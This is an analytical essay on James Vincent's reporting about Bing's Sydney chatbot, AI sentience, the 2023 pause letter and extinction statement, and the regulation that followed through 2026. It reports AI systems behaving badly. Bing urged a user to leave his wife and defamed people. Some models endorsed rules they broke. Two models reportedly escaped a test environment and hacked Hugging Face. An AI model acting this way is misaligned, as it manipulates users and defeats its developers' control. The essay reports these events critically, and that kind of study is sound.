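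Vincent has good evidence for the third step. In the 1960s a simple chatbot called ELIZA captivated its users, and its designer, Joseph Weizenbaum, was struck that brief exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Vincent writes that ELIZA could only repeat a few stock phrases, but it also turned users' sentences back on them as questions, which makes it an even better example of a mirror. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, which Google called "wholly unfounded". The week Vincent's essay appeared, users of the companion app Replika were mourning chatbots that had stopped engaging in romantic roleplay.

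The essay mainly criticizes Roose and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Vincent quotes both of them saying that Sydney was not sentient, but he thought they wanted to believe it was.

Thompson had first written about Bing's factual errors. In *From Bing to Sydney* (2023) he decided that this focus was "missing the point", because the remarkable thing was the chatbot's personality. He called Sydney "her", and admitted in the same sentence that he was anthropomorphising. Six weeks later, in *ChatGPT Gets a Computer* (2023), he still considered his encounter with Sydney the most remarkable computing experience of his life. He also felt "a bit of empathy for Lemoine", though he repeated that he didn't think Sydney was sentient.

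Roose's account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), is closer to Vincent's than the essay suggests. Bing had declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose wrote that the model was guessing which answers suited the context, perhaps drawing on novels in which an AI seduces a human, and he admitted that he had pushed it. He worried that such systems might learn to persuade people to do harmful things, a concern that doesn't depend on sentience and that Vincent left out.

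Vincent has a stronger case on presentation. The New York Times printed the whole transcript, and its first headline said that the chat "Reveals Its Feelings". Still, a chatbot can unsettle people who don't believe it is sentient. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, the Associated Press reporter whom Bing compared to Hitler was unsettled even though he knew it couldn't think or feel. Vincent admitted that he had felt similarly.

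The mirror metaphor is also slightly misleading because it leaves out the company that made the chatbot. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* raises this objection about Tay, and quotes the researcher Caroline Sinders, who called a bot that people can teach to be racist "a design flaw". Microsoft had instructed Bing to be "interesting, entertaining and engaging", and chose when to release it. Vincent notes that the makers of these programs design them in ways that encourage delusions, but he spends far more of the essay on the people who were fooled.

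### Was Vincent right to be certain?

Vincent writes that we know "for certain" that no language model is sentient, including Bing and ChatGPT, but his premises don't establish that. If a system can mimic speech without feeling anything, its speech is poor evidence of feeling, but it doesn't follow that the system feels nothing. The example of Weizenbaum's users shows only that people's impressions are unreliable.

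A defender of the essay could reply that anyone who claims that a program has feelings bears the burden of proof. That is reasonable, and it supports the more modest conclusion that nobody had good evidence Bing was sentient, which Thompson and Roose could both have accepted.

Much of the argument depends on the word "autocomplete," which accurately describes how a language model produces text but reveals little about what happens inside the model between one word and the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets and found that it often chose a rhyme word before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme. So at least one later model plans ahead, which most people wouldn't expect of autocomplete. Planning ahead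 doesn't show that a model has feelings, though, and the experiment tested a different model from Bing's.

A chatbot's own statements don't settle whether it is sentient either. They sometimes match its behaviour. In *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, models rated themselves as worse after training had made them behave worse. But Baines and colleagues compared the two dispatcher models, one that usually followed the charter and one that usually didn't, and found that both endorsed it about equally in ordinary chat. Developers also train many chatbots to deny having inner states, which is the subject of *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*. A modern chatbot's polite denial is therefore not much better evidence than Sydney's statement that it wanted to be alive.

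Companies still disagree about this in 2026. Business Standard, in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), reports that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake, and has banned extreme cruelty towards them. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Vincent's essay is much closer to Suleyman's view. He may well have been right about the Bing of 2023, but he claimed more certainty than his argument justified.

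### Misbehaviour without feelings

Whether or not Bing felt anything, its behavior mattered to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Evan Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have trained it. He worried that failures like these might be harder to remove from larger models.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the Associated Press that Bing sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. He called it "disingenuous" of Microsoft to treat this as a matter of tone.

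Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, accepted most of Vincent's explanation. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he guessed that Bing was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before" and had not developed goals of its own. He added that this could still be dangerous. A system that can only talk does limited damage by playing a rogue AI, but one that can send emails or run programs might do what the character would do. Karnofsky didn't think Bing itself posed any risk of global catastrophe, but he was disturbed that nobody could clearly explain its behaviour while companies were racing to build more powerful systems in the same way. He expected Microsoft to make Bing less strange without much difficulty and feared that this would falsely reassure people.

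## The pause letter, the extinction statement and existential risk

In the spring of 2023, two short public documents brought existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, into the general news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the pause letter, which called for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a single 22-word sentence. Vincent wrote The Verge's news report on each.

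### The report on the pause letter

OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, two weeks before the letter. Vincent accurately reported the letter's demands in *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, published on 29 March 2023. The signatories wanted every lab to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a pause if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

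Besides Musk, Vincent named the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, the author Yuval Noah Harari, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, among others. He warned readers to treat new names with caution because people had reportedly added some as a joke, including that of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The warning was justified because Altman's name had appeared on the list and then vanished, and Time could not verify every signature, as Perrigo (2023) reported for the magazine in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*.

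Vincent attributed the letter's claims about danger to its signatories, writing of risks that they "claim this software poses". He was less careful with their claim that companies were racing each other. He wrote in his own voice that Google and Microsoft were rushing out products and often sidelining their earlier safety concerns, and that Altman was partly responsible for the race.

He also made two forecasts without attributing them to anyone. He wrote that the letter was unlikely to affect the current climate in AI research. But he saw it as a sign of growing opposition to a "ship it now and fix it later" approach, and wrote that this opposition might reach legislators.

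The main weakness of Vincent's report is that nobody in it explains why they signed or why they object, so a reader could easily assume that all the signatories feared the same thing. Marcus, for example, did not expect machines to escape human control any time soon. According to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), he was more worried about "mediocre AI" that criminals or terrorists could use to trick people. The same article quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor, who liked the idea of a pause but found the letter vague and thought Musk hypocritical because Tesla had fought hard against accountability for its self-driving software.

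Four AI experts whose work the letter cited also expressed concern about it, but not until two days after his report. Reuters covered their concerns in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

### The report on the extinction statement

The signatories of the second document agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton are two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on AI. In *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, published on 30 May 2023, Vincent noted, without giving a reason, that the third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press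 Release* (2023), none of Meta's leaders had signed either.

Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, had told The New York Times that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. Vincent connected this to the pause letter, which some experts had rejected because they thought it overstated the risk and others because they disliked its remedy. The one-sentence extinction statement avoided the second objection by proposing no remedy.

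Vincent then summarised the debate, first describing its details as "often interminable" and "based on hypothetical scenarios" in which AI systems quickly become more capable and stop working safely. He covered the case for concern in about 40 words, all attributed to "many experts". They saw the rapid progress of language models as evidence of more to come, and thought sufficiently sophisticated systems might become impossible to control.

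Vincent gave the case against about 70 words. Sceptics pointed out that AI couldn't even drive a car, and asked what chance it had of matching every other human accomplishment in the coming years. In the middle of this argument, Vincent wrote in his own voice that fully self-driving cars were "still far from a reality", which supports the sceptics on a point of fact. He gave the other side no similar support. But he quoted Hendrycks for two paragraphs and named no sceptic. Those quotes are about why the statement was so short and how many people in the industry were worried, not why they should be.

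The summary of the case for worrying also leaves out a step, because a more capable system isn't necessarily dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives a fuller version. AI systems may take over the work of designing their successors, so that each generation builds the next faster than people could. If a system's goals differ from what its developers intended, in ways that only appear once it has more power or independence, they may have little time to notice and correct the problem. The argument needs both parts, because rapid improvement would be much less frightening if developers could reliably check a system's goals, and a system with bad goals would be easier to stop if it improved slowly.

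Vincent finished with harms that he said both sides acknowledged: mass surveillance, faulty "predictive policing" and misinformation. Most people in the debate probably did acknowledge them, but he didn't mention that many disagreed about whether talk of extinction drew attention away from those harms.

### The same story in two other newspapers

Vincent took his Hendrycks quotes from The New York Times, crediting the newspaper. The newspaper's article, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), has more about politics. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had met President Biden that month, and Altman had proposed government licences for makers of the largest models and an international body like the one for nuclear energy. Roose also pointed out that it was odd for executives to warn about a technology that many of them were racing to build. Neither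 journalist names his sceptics, but Roose's make a different argument, that today's AI is too immature to threaten humanity and that its biased and incorrect answers matter more.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) is the most skeptical of the three. It quotes the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had previously asked for rules and then helped write them. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that apocalyptic warnings served Altman's marketing strategy.

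Vincent didn't discuss motives in May, which is surprising after his remark about Altman in March. Readers needed to know that some signatories stood to gain. But a motive doesn't show that a warning is false, and Hinton, who had just left Google, had less to gain than some of the others.

### Capability overhang, Sutskever and Hinton

Vincent had written about unknown dangers in AI before either document appeared. In a December 2022 article on ChatGPT, he explained "capability overhang", meaning abilities a model has that researchers haven't yet found. A friend who had never formally learned to program had used ChatGPT to write a spreadsheet macro, saving himself a few hours at work. Vincent thought millions of users would discover far more of these abilities than any laboratory could, along with new threats. He listed student essays, lost creative work, spam, false statements and biased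 images as threats, but not extinction.

The same idea supports the more serious warnings, although Vincent didn't take the argument that far. Developers who don't know what a model can do can't rule out dangerous capabilities.

Vincent's best reporting on the subject is probably his interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, he asked Sutskever why the company had published almost nothing about how it built the model. Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier policy of sharing its research, "Flat out, we were wrong." He gave two reasons for withholding the details, competition and safety. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", he said, but he expected that to change as models became more powerful.

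Vincent pressed Sutskever on a third possible reason, that OpenAI was hiding its training data to avoid copyright suits. Sutskever replied that training data was a form of technology. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. Vincent also interviewed Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who said that people couldn't judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what was in it, and Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, who wanted independent outsiders to scrutinise such decisions. Interviews like these would have improved both later news reports.

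Sutskever forecast that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that making AI models freely available was unwise, but that hasn't happened. Altman said in early 2025 that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). The argument continued into the summer of 2026, when Willison (2026) described a new public letter defending open models and Anthropic's separate reply to it.

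Ricker, not Vincent, wrote The Verge's report on Hinton's departure from Google, *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google with regrets and fears*, dated 1 May 2023. It summarised an interview Hinton had given to The New York Times. Hinton was worried first about misinformation, then about jobs, and in the longer run about humanity, as AI begins to write and run its own code. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

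### No pause followed

Vincent's first forecast was right. No lab adopted the six-month pause, and Musk himself was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT. The forecast was also fairly safe, since the institute could not enforce its demand and Perrigo found that no OpenAI employee had signed by the day before publication.

The signatories of 2023 had wanted all the leading labs to stop training together. The nearest things to such a pause came more than three years later and for other reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Earlier that summer, Anthropic had suspended two models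 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, but this restricted the use of finished models rather than training.

The breach also makes Vincent's phrase "hypothetical scenarios" partly outdated. Human extinction is still hypothetical, but AI systems have now acted outside their developers' control. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own.

People inside the labs have changed their attitude more than their behaviour. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including Sutskever's. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, though none of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement.

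They asked for less than the pause letter's signatories had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary. The text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to an "option to buy time". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

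They cite competition as their reason for not acting alone. A lab that slows down by itself loses ground to its rivals, and a country that does so may lose ground to China. This also helps explain why the 2023 letter failed, since even a lab whose leaders fully agreed with it had a strong reason to wait for the others.

### What reached lawmakers

Vincent's second forecast, that opposition might reach legislators, also came true, though he hedged it so heavily that it could hardly have been wrong. The European Union was already negotiating AI rules when he wrote, as GBH noted. Seven weeks later, Altman testified before the US Senate. In November 2023, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, notes that existential risk had by then come up in the White House and Downing Street.

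In the US, states passed the first binding AI laws. In September 2026, the legislators who led the writing of three state laws on the most advanced AI told AI companies in a letter that coordinated efforts to slow development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Congress has moved more slowly. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on another AI bill, Solender (2026) reported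 in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
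- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to the pause letter, because it would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Like the other two, it is not law, and it has only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

It's hard to say how much of this goes back to 2023. The organisations behind the two documents are still involved. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm both signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that calls the risks from the most advanced systems "plausibly existential". But the letter bases its demand for binding standards on that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and Axios also attributes the new momentum to the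 labs' own disclosures. The events of 2026 probably did more to get bills written than the 2023 campaigns did, though the campaigns may have made the idea of existential risk respectable.

### Self-driving cars since 2023

The sceptics' example has become less convincing. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was running driverless taxis in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month it opened the service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) used state data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 50% more than a year earlier.

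"Far from a reality" is no longer a fair description, although a strict reader could still defend the word "fully". Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. From July to September, its remote staff helped a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides in California, and the company reported 201 collisions there, a count that includes even minor contact. The cars also run only in areas Waymo has chosen.

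The argument was weak even when its example was sound. Driving is difficult partly because a single mistake in traffic can kill someone, whereas a hacking program can fail a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. AI systems broke into a company's servers in the same summer that Waymo was keeping its taxis off the freeway, so failure at one task is weak evidence about the danger from another. The success of robotaxis doesn't show that AI might cause extinction either, but only removes one reason to doubt it.

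### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In May 2023, Vincent left out the already common objection that hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from concrete harms. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute made this argument in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, citing exploited labour, stolen data and the environmental impact of computing, and called the extinction statement "self-serving hype". Hendrycks replied that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them. The journal Nature sided with Baker in an editorial the same year.

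In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of this objection that concerns the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

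As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted *p* is roughly the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

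| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
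| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it, although that experiment had no British participants and so wasn't an exact repeat. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

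These are good experiments, but they address a narrow question. People answered after reading five headlines, which is very different from following months of news coverage. They also rated each kind of risk separately, so someone could be very worried about both, whereas a government department or research funder has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

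The September 2026 letter to the Senate offers weak and mixed evidence on that second question. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which campaign on behalf of consumers, children and the public, signed it alongside the groups that had warned of extinction, so the two causes can work together. But the letter presents standards for the most advanced AI as the minimum Congress should pass, and lists further protections for children who use chatbots among the other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".
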